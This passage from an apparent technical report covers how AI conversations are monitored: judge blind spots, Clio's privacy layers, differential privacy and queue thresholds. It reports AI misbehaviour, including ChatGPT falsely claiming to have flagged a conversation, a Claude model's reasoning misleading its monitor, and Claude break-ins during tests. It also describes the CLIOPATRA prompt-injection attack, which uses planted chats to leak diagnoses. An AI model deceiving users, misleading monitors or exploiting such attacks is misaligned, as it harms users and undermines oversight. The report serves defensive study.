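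Some users may think they have made a report when they haven't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full chat history of a man named Brooks, whose conversations with ChatGPT had drawn him into delusions. Adler found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Someone who believes such a claim has less reason to contact the company directly.

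Finally, a team could look at conversations on which two judges disagree. Potts and Sudhof compared the labels that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave to 10,000 transcripts. When the judges read the transcripts directly, they disagreed on 14% of them about whether there was a failure and how visible it was. When they worked from a list of signals that models had already extracted, such as the user expressing frustration, they disagreed on 6%. Even at the lower rate, the judges would disagree on 600,000 conversations a day in the running example. Most would probably be borderline cases of ordinary failures, because the judges were labelling ordinary failures.

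Disagreement is more useful after something has already raised suspicion. In one part of *Catching One in Five*, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems with an ordering agent, and a second check that tried to refute each one confirmed 85 (58%). This kind of check can remove false alarms, but it can't find problems the first reviewers missed.

### Searching agent transcripts

Long agent sessions are harder to judge than chats, and Transluce built Docent to speed up reviewing them. Users originally wrote a rubric describing the behaviour they wanted to find, but Transluce no longer recommends this as the main method. A coding agent now turns the investigator's question into an analysis plan.

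The question can be open-ended. In an example from Transluce, a user asks Docent to find the decisive failure in each run without saying what kind of failure to expect. The software then divides the failures into smaller and smaller groups until each group describes a problem specific enough to fix. The user also asks for failures that are common in the collection, so a single dangerous one could be lost during grouping. A safety team would do better to read the individual answers that describe the most severe failures before the software groups them.

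Inspect Scout, from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs a set of scanners on transcripts. Some use language models and others match patterns. They look for predefined problems, such as signs that the test environment is set up incorrectly or that the model suspects it is being tested. Even a dull technical check for setup faults can lead to a serious finding, since one such fault gave Claude internet access in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

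Once a team has discovered a new problem, it can add examples of it to a judge's prompt. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating and measured recall, the share of cheating the judges caught, at a false-positive rate of 5%. GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36% to 44%, but recall for GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on those particular tricks. Keeping the open-ended question in a separate prompt is therefore safer than continuing to add known problems to it.

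### Fiction, exercises and quoted distress

A judge has to work out whether alarming text refers to anything real. In the gift card case, OpenAI's judges mistook quoted distress for the user's own, and the mistake happened to expose a possible scam. If a judge makes the same mistake with a suicidal character in a user's novel, it will raise a false alarm.

There is little published data on how often AI judges over-flag dark fiction, but hacking exercises pose a similar problem. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity classifiers on the transcripts of three of Claude's break-ins. The classifiers flagged all three within the first 7,000 tokens, long before Claude reached any outside system, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during its cybersecurity tests because they flag so much.

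Telling the judge to allow such exercises could make it miss real attacks. Anthropic also tested the classifier that checks its coding agent's actions before they run. The classifier is told not to block intended hacking exercises. It would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in one break-in and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's in another, but only 7% of an internal research model's in a third. Anthropic thinks the exemption may partly explain the low rate, since the third transcript looked unusually like a normal exercise. A judge told to ignore dark fiction could similarly miss a user who presents a real plan as a story.

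### Blind spots in the judge

A judge may accept the same bad argument as the model it is judging. In the incident with the malicious PyPI package, Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor, which was itself a Claude model. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the messages, tool calls and results.

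Removing the reasoning doesn't always work, however. In the research model's break-in, the monitor flagged something only when it was given the model's reasoning, which described the harm the model was causing. A team that can afford it should run the judge both with and without the reasoning.

Anthropic also showed individual tool results from the PyPI incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. So the same model can be a better judge if it hasn't first read a long argument for the wrong conclusion.

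Measured failure rates may also be too low when a model grades its own work. In Potts and Sudhof's test on the 2,000 old prompts, Opus 4.6 graded replies from four newer models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 itself. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the new ones. The newer models are surely better, but any error Opus 4.6 can't recognise would count as a success. Sheahan's best judge, GPT-5, also graded some of its own replies, but human experts' labels provided an independent check on severity in that study.

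Sometimes a judge detects a problem that its scoring form has no place for. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge could score an ordering agent only on whether it understood the request, matched the brand's voice and personalised its replies. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about errors in the customer's basket or in the order confirmation step, and it scored 113 of them under brand voice. In some conversations, a customer mentioned a newly discovered dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should check the basket for dairy first, but these cases were also scored under brand voice.

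The alarm responded only to technical failures and a few fixed rules, so none of the judge's notes triggered it. Much of the judge's very low recall therefore came from the system around the judge. An open-ended judge needs an "other" category, and someone has to read what it puts there.

### Harms that leave users content

Potts and Sudhof found that 79% of the failures in their sample were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Of the rest, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. Most of the failures were ordinary quality problems, so the figures don't show how often users overlook dangerous behaviour. Many of the conversations also contained only one message from the user, which left no opportunity to react. But even in longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible. Sheahan's judges look for subtler changes than an open complaint, so they may catch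 some of these, but they have nothing to detect when a user is pleased with a harmful reply.

Flattery has this effect. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI tested on some of its users in April 2025. Those users preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to agree with people and keep them talking, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Two days later, it decided to withdraw the update after users complained that it was absurdly flattering. The company had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

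The version that OpenAI went back to was also too flattering, and by then some people were already in trouble. In March, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was helping them solve the mysteries of the universe.

OpenAI didn't see how widespread such conversations were because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. *The New York Times*, for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote their report, later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died.

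The company had some warning as early as 2020, when its researchers worried about users becoming dependent on Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology. An employee who tested the underlying model with questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. But staff concerns like these don't lead to flagged conversations until someone sets up a search for them.

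An open-ended judge might have found the problem sooner if it had read the right conversations. A search for worsening sentiment could have missed the people who wrote those delighted emails, whereas a random sample would have selected users regardless of their mood. If possible signs of psychosis or mania were as common that spring as OpenAI estimated in October, a week of conversations from 10,000 random users would have included about seven people with such signs. The judge would also have needed to be asked how the user was doing, because a judge asked only about the assistant's mistakes can miss a person in danger.

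## Protecting privacy while conversations are analysed

A judge that checks a week of conversations from 10,000 random users for signs of psychosis also reads what they wrote about their marriages, debts and illnesses. Nearly all of these users have done nothing that calls for review. Companies limit this intrusion by showing staff summaries instead of conversations, restricting who can open the originals, or not keeping them. Each of these protections makes some safety problems harder to find.

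### Clio's four privacy layers

Clio has four layers of privacy protection when Anthropic's staff use it for research. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private details. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that describes each remaining cluster also has instructions to leave out private details. Finally, another model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

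Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. The auditing model scores text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and 3 or above is acceptable. A request for a jingle for a named start-up scores 2. An email inviting relatives to Springfield, Ohio, scores 3, because it narrows the writer down only to several thousand people. The score does not depend on how sensitive the subject is. The auditor's instructions, reprinted in *CLIOPATRA*, include a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts as an example of a 5.

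To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on 5,000 conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

This is good evidence that accidental leaks are rare, but the auditor was checking a process that it was also part of. It had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, and an error rate of 2% is larger than the 1.5% it measured in the summaries. Those could be mostly false alarms, or the auditor could have missed others. (The test examples were deliberately hard, so it may make fewer mistakes on ordinary text.)

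The benefit of having several layers also depends on whether they miss the same details. If the two instructions and the audit each independently missed 1 private detail in 10, only 1 in 1,000 would get past all three. But all three rely on language models, which may well overlook the same details, a risk that Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge.

### What safety runs leave out

When Anthropic runs Clio for safety purposes, it switches off two of these layers, the minimum cluster size and the audit. A small number of authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for customers, describes this as a different version of Clio. Designated members of the Trust and Safety team can also open flagged conversations in a secure environment.

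Safety work needs these exceptions. A minimum cluster size would hide one person planning a poisoning, or a fraud run from three accounts. The audit would delete a cluster about threatening a clinic's staff because the description names the clinic, the detail that makes it urgent. Safety staff also need to trace clusters back to accounts to act on cases like the keyword spam.

Most of the people who lose privacy in a review have done nothing wrong. In the running example, staff who read every flagged conversation would open 99,990 harmless ones a day, about 111 for every real problem found. Auditing unflagged conversations for missed cases also intrudes on people. If 10% of raw conversations contain private information, reading 3,000 unflagged ones exposes about 300 people's private details.

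More precise flagging protects users' privacy and saves reviewers time. With a second automated filter that removed nine-tenths of the false flags, people would read about 90,000 fewer harmless conversations a day. Reviewers can also read a summary first and open the full text only if the summary suggests a violation, as they do with Anthropic's summaries of computer-use sessions.

Outsiders mostly have to take the access limits on trust. Tamkin and colleagues discussed Clio, including government access to the data, with civil society organisations. Clio doesn't support analysis by location, which the researchers list among the measures that limit its potential for misuse.

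### An attack on the research version

Protections that prevent accidental leaks may not stop a deliberate attack. *CLIOPATRA*, from researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google Research, tests whether an outsider could use Clio to learn a particular person's medical history. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis.

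The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio is likely to put them in the same cluster. The planted text also contains instructions to the models that write the summaries (prompt injection). If this works, the cluster's description includes the diagnosis, and the attacker can read it once the results are public. The minimum cluster size offers little protection because the planted conversations count towards it.

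The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, and used synthetic medical chats as targets. In most tests, they mixed each of 100 target chats with 1,000 conversations from WildChat. The attack recovered the diagnosis from up to 65% of the target chats, with almost no wrong answers.

The 65% figure comes from a copy of Clio running on Qwen models, although Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. With Claude models, the attack gave an answer for 17% of the targets and was right every time. A model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed the right disease for more targets, 22%, but someone relying on its guesses can't tell which ones are correct. Among the targets for whom the attack gave an answer, guessing would have been right less than a quarter of the time.

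The attack succeeded much less often in larger samples. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of targets in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. Anthropic's published runs have used hundreds of thousands of conversations or more. The researchers reply that a privacy system has to protect everyone, so exposing two people out of 100 is still a serious breach.

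Some private details got past the first layer without any help from the attacker. Claude 3 Haiku left the disease in 49% of its summaries of the target chats and the person's gender in 53%. This is compatible with the 1.5% that Tamkin and colleagues measured, because their sample covered every kind of conversation and their scale doesn't count a disease as private unless it helps to identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* argues that a disease often does help to identify someone when a reader combines it with an age, a gender and some outside knowledge.

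The audit did worst of all. It flagged none of the 163 clusters the researchers tested it on, although their descriptions had revealed a diagnosis. More than half got a perfect 5, partly because they contained no names and the auditing model treated age and gender as common information. By the rule of three, the auditor probably catches fewer than 2% of leaks like these. It was 98% accurate on Anthropic's own examples, which included names, addresses and financial details, but that accuracy didn't extend to this kind of leak.

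The attack also recovered secret software keys from 56 of 100 coding chats. But the researchers had written those chats to ask the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the keys easier to recover.

### Anthropic's response and the outside audit

When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic questioned how feasible it was but acknowledged the overall risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter access to Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) later described the spring pilot, which gave outside researchers access to Clio's results but not to Clio itself.

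Anthropic could review the three teams' work only for user privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Its staff read every cluster description before sharing it. They altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, as well as the Oxford question that had misleading results. Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described misuse and withheld details only where they showed how users had got around its safeguards. It also passes aggregated data on violations to its safety staff, so research can lead to a safety investigation without identifying anyone.

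Anthropic then gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they did work out that one cluster involved a particular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

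The audit started from finished results, so it couldn't test what would happen if someone planted conversations beforehand. Anthropic considered that possibility separately and judged it impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know the research question or the sampling dates. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a tight cluster and get past both automated and human review.

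The sampling argument is strong when the attacker is after one person. If a study samples 250,000 of the 300 million conversations that the service in the running example handles in a month, the target's conversation has a 1 in 1,200 chance of being included. To get 50 planted conversations into the sample, the attacker would have to plant about 60,000.

*CLIOPATRA* counters that wider access gives outside researchers, or people who know them, both the means and a motive to plant conversations, and that the audit didn't consider this combination. It also cites Anthropic's own September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already send conversations in very large numbers.

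Anthropic considered outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who design malicious studies, but treated them as separate threats. The pilot partnerships began in February and the conversations came from April and May, so a dishonest partner could have known the question while there was still time to plant conversations. Human review is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because *CLIOPATRA* includes a disguised version of the attack that produces harmless-looking descriptions. A better test would let auditors plant conversations in a real study and try the attack on invented targets.

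### Summaries that quote users

A badly designed summary can leak private details even if nobody attacks it. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted identifying strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. Software then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples. Planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96.2%).

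Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) leaked, so the average user's risk was much smaller than the cluster figure might suggest. But the result shows why summaries shouldn't include quotations. Clio is instructed to write a general description, so the 96.2% isn't an estimate of how often Clio leaks.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used pattern matching to remove email addresses, phone numbers and similar text. Nothing leaked, but the test was limited because the patterns also covered strings that looked like the planted ones. Mehta notes that pattern matching would miss a description of a person, such as a developer from Palo Alto who posted about a start-up on a certain date. A cluster of 25 conversations may also come from fewer than 25 people, so Clio counts accounts as well.

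These protections reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The missing clusters were small and together contained only about 7% of the planted strings. Their absence would matter little to someone studying broad trends, but a safety team looking for rare behaviour would lose the clusters most likely to contain it.

### Differential privacy

Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee, and even exact totals can expose an individual. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium. Even if Clio hides the last category because it is too small, a reader can work out that exactly one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it helps someone learn something about an identifiable person or group.

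Differential privacy prevents such deductions by adding random noise. Imagine running the same analysis twice, once with a certain person's conversation in the data and once without it. The analysis is differentially private if every possible result is nearly as likely in one run as in the other, so that nobody can tell from the result whether the conversation was there. Liu and colleagues use the standard definition:

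Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the analysis, x and x′ are two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation, and E is any set of possible results. ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, including that one conversation can make a result at most about 4% more likely. If ε is 1 and δ is still zero, it can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely.

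For a simple count with ε = 1, the software adds a random whole number that is usually between −3 and 3. The 29 conversations in the example might be reported as 28 or 31, so subtraction no longer proves that one conversation is left over. This noise doesn't grow with the count, so it barely affects a cluster of 10,000 conversations but can easily obscure the size of a cluster of three.

### How Urania applies it, and what gets lost

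Urania, the Google system that writes cluster descriptions from a fixed list of keywords, adds this kind of noise to the cluster centres, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts. The counts come from a language model that reads a sample of conversations from each cluster and chooses up to five keywords for each conversation. The model that writes the description receives only the most common keywords.

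This limits the harm from prompt injection. Even if planted text took over the model that picks the keywords, the target's conversation could still contribute only five keywords to the noisy counts. The last model sees only the result of those counts, so nothing it does can weaken the privacy guarantee.

Liu and colleagues tested several settings on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the topics in non-private summaries also appeared in the private ones. The total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for each step, so the table adds together those for choosing the keyword list, clustering, estimating cluster sizes and counting keywords.

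| Privacy setting | Total ε | Largest factor by which one conversation can change a result's likelihood | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unlimited | unlimited | 90.7% |
| Very low | 17 | about 24 million | 72.3% |
| Low | 14 | about 1.2 million | 46.1% |
| Medium | 8 | about 3,000 | 27.1% |
| High | 5 | about 150 | 7.8% |

The factors are worst-case limits, and a real leak could be much smaller. Still, the number of topic clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one, before the formal guarantee became even moderately strong. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering drops certain kinds of conversation, but couldn't tell which.

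An AI judge preferred the private summaries that survived to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because the keyword list kept them short and focused. However, when the judge scored the summaries separately on how well they described the original conversations, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

*CLIOPATRA* also tested its attack on Urania, with very weak privacy settings. With Claude models and ε = 25, only 48% of the attack's answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, 65% were correct. Peter Kairouz of Google Research worked on both Urania and *CLIOPATRA*, so this isn't an independent comparison, but the direction of the result is what the theory predicts.

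Formal privacy guarantees are still unusual in tools of this kind. *SHIP* (2026) studies five methods that have them and leaves out most other systems because they don't maintain differential privacy through the whole process.

Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. The analysis produced about 800 usable clusters, on subjects such as restaurant menus and portraits in the style of oil paintings. The large sample made this possible, because noise matters less when counts are high. The noise still prevented precise comparisons of the language people used, and the analysis left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

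### Why a guarantee can hide a dangerous person

Differential privacy makes the result almost the same whether or not any one conversation is in the data. A safety team looking for one dangerous conversation needs the opposite. The definition shows how sharp the conflict is. Let E be the event that the results alert the team to a particular plan to poison someone. Let r be the chance of this alert when the conversation is in the data, and f the chance of the same alert when it isn't. Then

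r ≤ e^ε × f + δ

With Google's privacy budget (ε) of 0.04 and a false-alarm chance of 1%, the chance of detecting the plan is at most 1.04%, hardly better than raising alarms at random. A 90% chance of detection would require an ε of at least 4.5, or at least 9.1 if the false-alarm chance had to be 1 in 10,000. These are theoretical best cases, and the topic coverage in Urania's tests suggests that a real system would do much worse.

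A better algorithm can't remove this limit, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy. But the guarantee weakens as a group of conversations gets larger, so differential privacy hides large patterns less well. For a network with 300 conversations in the sample, a budget of 0.04 per conversation becomes 12 for the whole group, so its cluster could still be detected.

By the same arithmetic, heavy users get weaker protection. One conversation could make a result up to 4% more likely, but someone with 100 conversations in the data has a combined budget of 4, so their presence could make a result up to 55 times as likely. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

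A company can reasonably use differential privacy for the statistics it publishes and a separate, tightly restricted system for safety investigations. Urania's guarantee covers only the summaries it releases and doesn't limit who can read the stored conversations.

### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

Many people read conversations for reasons that have little to do with safety investigations. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. The contractors rate and criticise the replies to help OpenAI improve the model. Internal documents show them training ChatGPT to be less flattering and to stop presenting itself as human.

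The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Removing a name may not be enough, because a long conversation about someone's job, town and divorce can still identify them. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

One person who works with the prompts told Cox that they didn't think users knew about this. A user who has read only about small, authorised safety teams could easily underestimate how many people may see a conversation. The contractors' work may well make ChatGPT safer, since flattery caused some of its worst failures. But unlike a search for dangerous users, rating typical replies can be done with volunteers' conversations, so a company doesn't need those of people who never expected a stranger to read them.

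### Encryption and conversations that nobody keeps

OpenAI has proposed a much stricter limit on human access. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), it says it plans to add client-side encryption, which would make a user's messages unreadable to everyone else, including OpenAI. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, could reach a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers.

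The announcement doesn't explain where the automated checks would run or how a flagged conversation would become readable. Recall would also be hard to measure. Reviewers could still work out precision from the cases they received, but they could no longer read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many cases the software had missed. The company would have to test the software on invented conversations or those of volunteers, who are unlikely to include people planning a crime.

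OpenAI announced the plan during a lawsuit in which *The New York Times* had demanded 20 million randomly chosen ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, down from the 1.4 billion it first asked for. OpenAI was opposing the demand and removing personal details from the conversations in case it lost. The dispute shows that a company can't fully control who reads the logs it keeps, even if it has good reasons to store them and limits its own staff's access.

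The surest way to protect a conversation's privacy is not to store it. Tamkin and colleagues excluded certain customers with zero-retention agreements from Clio, including its safety runs, and the *Times* demand didn't cover OpenAI's business or API customers. Software can still check unstored conversations as they pass through, but nobody can cluster them later or search them after discovering a new kind of misuse. If a tenth of the traffic in the running example went unstored, a million conversations a day would be missing from every later search and random sample.

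Keeping logs for a limited time is a compromise, but some problems take longer to find. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, the retention period for its most capable models, the evidence of Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would have been gone six weeks before anyone looked.

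## Setting thresholds and ordering the review queue

Having a person read a transcript takes staff time and reduces a user's privacy, so a review team needs a rule for which transcripts justify review. The team will rarely have time to read every transcript that qualifies, so it also needs an order in which to read them.

### When one transcript is worth reading

Let q be the probability that a transcript contains a real problem, given everything the software knows about it. Let H be the harm that a review would avert if the problem is real, and c the cost of reading. Reading averts q × H on average, so a person should read the transcript if

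q × H > c

Dividing both sides by H gives the threshold. Reading is worthwhile when q is above c / H.

Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each transcript and reads for six hours a day, completing 72 reviews. If the reviewer costs the company $360 a day, each review costs $5. In the running example, about 1 in 112 flagged transcripts contains a real problem, so an average flag is worth reading if catching a real problem would prevent more than about $560 of harm. A flag for a possible $2,000 fraud is therefore worth reading at that rate, but a flag for a nuisance that does $50 of harm is worth reading only if the chance of a real problem is above 10%.

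H covers only the harm that a review can still prevent. If a fraudster emptied a victim's bank account a month ago, a review may do little for that victim, although closing the fraudster's account could protect the next one. The loss of privacy counts toward c, along with the reviewer's time. Nobody can measure H and c exactly, but rough ratios are still useful. A team that considers one kind of harm a thousand times worse than another should set a threshold a thousand times lower for it.

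A detector's score is usually not a probability, so a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance of a real problem. To find q, the actual chance, people have to read samples from each score range and count the real problems. In the earlier sampling example, about 1 in 1,250 transcripts just below the threshold contained a real problem. At $5 a review, those transcripts are worth reading if catching a real problem would avert more than $6,250 of harm. A threshold that suits ordinary fraud is therefore much too high for threats to life.

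The average for a whole queue can also mislead, because it can hide low-scoring flags that aren't worth reading. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring flags contain 700 of the 900 real cases, and the other 90,890 contain 200. If a review averts $1,000 of harm in each real case, the average flag is worth about $9, which is more than it costs to read. But flags in the lower-scoring group are worth only $2.20 each, less than half the cost of reading them. The team should stop at the score where the next review would cost more than the harm it is expected to avert.

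### Ranking transcripts when time is short

If the team can't read everything that passes the test, it should start with the transcripts that avert the most expected harm per minute of reading. With t as the reading time in minutes, the ranking score is

q × H / t

The table splits H into the harm if nobody acts and the share of that harm a review today would prevent. Harm is measured in arbitrary points because only the relative sizes affect the queue order.

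| Transcript | Chance it is real | Harm if nobody acts | Share a review would prevent | Minutes to read | Harm averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible threat to someone's life | 2% | 10,000 | 30% | 10 | 6.0 |
| Agent using a password without permission | 30% | 500 | 60% | 20 | 4.5 |
| Advertising spam | 90% | 10 | 80% | 3 | 2.4 |
| Fraud that ended last month | 70% | 500 | 5% | 10 | 1.75 |

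The threat comes before the spam in the review queue, even though the spam is 45 times as likely to be real and takes a reviewer a third as long to check. The threat would stay ahead until the probability that it is real fell below 0.8%.

Severity is how much harm will occur if nobody acts, and urgency is how quickly the chance to prevent that harm is shrinking. If a reviewer doesn't open a report of a threat until tomorrow, it may be too late to help, whereas a case of old fraud will probably be much the same next week. Reversibility also matters, because waiting does less damage when someone can undo the harm later. For example, an agent deleting files is much less urgent if there is a backup, provided that nobody overwrites it in the meantime.

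The formula assumes that the team never gets to the transcripts at the bottom of the queue. If the team will read the whole queue by the end of the day, the order affects only how long each case waits. Reviewers should then start with the cases where an hour's delay does the most harm, again allowing for reading time. A severe case that won't change before evening can wait behind a milder one that is getting worse.

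A team needs to convert an AI judge's severity scores before multiplying them by a probability to order the queue. On a scale such as Sheahan's, from 0 to 7, a 6 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily twice as bad. It might be a hundred times as bad, in which case using the raw scores would put far too many minor problems at the top.

Existing tools supply different parts of the formula. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, describes a Google service that gives images and videos a higher review priority the more likely they are to show child sexual abuse. That priority estimates only q. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, labels some of its detections to show reviewers which are more urgent. In 2025, its software classified more than 3.8 million files as suspected new abuse material, or over 10,000 a day across its customers' platforms. At that volume, ordering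 a queue by likelihood alone could leave many urgent files far down.

OpenAI's guide recommends human review of signals with high confidence or high severity. This is a sensible shortcut, but it could exclude a case with a moderate chance of moderately serious harm, which may deserve review more than a case of near-certain but trivial harm.

### Adding a second judge

Ranking puts the best flags first but doesn't remove the false ones. In the running example, reading all 100,890 daily flags would take about 1,400 people. A second filter can make the job manageable. Suppose an AI judge, slower and more expensive than the classifier, reads every flagged transcript and keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones:

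900 × 0.90 = 810 true flags

99,990 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000 false flags

The queue falls to about 2,810 transcripts, and 39 people can read it. Precision, the share of flags that are real, rises from 0.9% to about 29%. (Those 39 people have to be at work every day. With a five-day week, the company would need to employ about 55.)

The judge lowers recall from 90% to 81%. The classifier already missed 100 of the day's 1,000 real cases, and the judge discards another 90. It discards 98,080 transcripts in all, of which about 1 in 1,090 is real. By the reading rule, at $5 a review, reading the discards is worthwhile only if reviewing a real case averts more than about $5,450 of harm. Losing those 90 cases may be acceptable for spam or small frauds, but for threats to life a team could reasonably have people read every flag, or set the judge to discard far fewer of them.

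Running the judge second keeps its cost down, because it reads only about 1% of the traffic. At one cent per transcript, judging the flagged conversations would cost about $1,000 a day, compared with $100,000 for all 10 million. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. It explains in its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content according to a written policy, that such models take too much time and computing power to run easily on everything. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what its internal version, Safety Reasoner, assesses. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so users don't have to wait, and can still intervene if the model detects something unsafe.

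The judge can't recover cases that the classifier doesn't flag. The classifier in Sharma and colleagues' study missed a little over 10% of the relevant conversations, so even a perfect judge couldn't have raised recall above 90%.

A team can lose fewer real cases by lowering the classifier's threshold, and the judge will remove most of the extra false flags. In the sampling example, the 100,000 transcripts just below the threshold contained about 80 real cases. If the judge read those transcripts and performed equally well on them, it would add 72 real cases and about 2,000 false flags to the queue. About 1 in 29 of the added transcripts would be real, a much higher rate than among the judge's discards. However, the judge may do worse on these transcripts, because whatever lowered their classifier scores may also make them harder to judge.

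### When both stages make the same mistake

The judge has to discard harmless conversations that looked harmful enough for the classifier to flag. If developers tested the judge on random harmless conversations, mostly about recipes and spreadsheets, a 2% false-positive rate is weak evidence of how it will handle hacking exercises or the combat statistics of fantasy monsters.

Suppose one in ten false flags is of a kind that the judge also often misclassifies, so it keeps half of these and 2% of the others. Then about 6,800 false flags get through each day instead of 2,000. Precision falls to 11%, and the team needs 106 reviewers instead of 39.

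| Arrangement | Real cases in queue | False flags in queue | Precision | Recall | Reviewers a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 90% | about 1,400 |
| Classifier, then judge | 810 | about 2,000 | 29% | 81% | 39 |
| The same, with shared errors | 810 | about 6,800 | 11% | 81% | 106 |
| Lower classifier threshold, then judge | 882 | about 4,000 | 18% | 88% | 68 |

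When the classifier and the judge would both miss a case, such as a disguised fraud, the classifier filters it out first, so the judge's failure to detect it doesn't reduce recall any further. But the team can't use the judge to find such cases among those the classifier missed, and improving only one stage won't bring them into the queue.

To predict the workload, the team should measure the judge's error rates on a sample of the classifier's flags. The team can also make it less likely that the judge repeats the classifier's mistakes by giving it evidence the classifier didn't have. For example, a judge given the whole conversation may be able to tell that a request for malware belongs to a university course, which a classifier can't tell from one message. Using a larger version of the same model on the same text is less likely to help.

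### How a small shortfall becomes a backlog

If the team has about 35 reviewers instead of 39, it can read only 2,500 of the 2,810 transcripts that arrive each day. The backlog grows by 310 a day and reaches 9,300 after 30 days. If reviewers read in order of arrival, a newly flagged transcript then waits almost four days. After a year, the backlog passes 113,000 and the wait is about 45 days.

At 29% precision, the 30-day backlog would contain nearly 2,700 real cases. Ranking doesn't shrink the backlog, but it puts the least valuable transcripts at the bottom. The ranking also needs updating, because a threat that mentions Friday is more urgent on Thursday than on Monday.

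Hiring four more people would only just match the average inflow. A busy day with 4,000 flags would leave about 1,200 unread, and the team would have no time to catch up. It needs spare capacity or a rule for closing low-ranked cases unread. Alternatively, it could raise the judge's threshold until about 2,400 flags arrive each day. Closing cases unread and raising the threshold both miss some real cases, as a growing backlog does. But the team has decided to accept these losses, knows which cases it skipped, and can sample them later.

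### Precision in tests and on live traffic

A team that plans its staffing from a detector's test results can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Recall and the false-positive rate may carry over from a test to real traffic, but precision also depends on how common the problem is. With r for recall and f for the false-positive rate,

true flags / false flags = (real cases / harmless cases) × (r / f)

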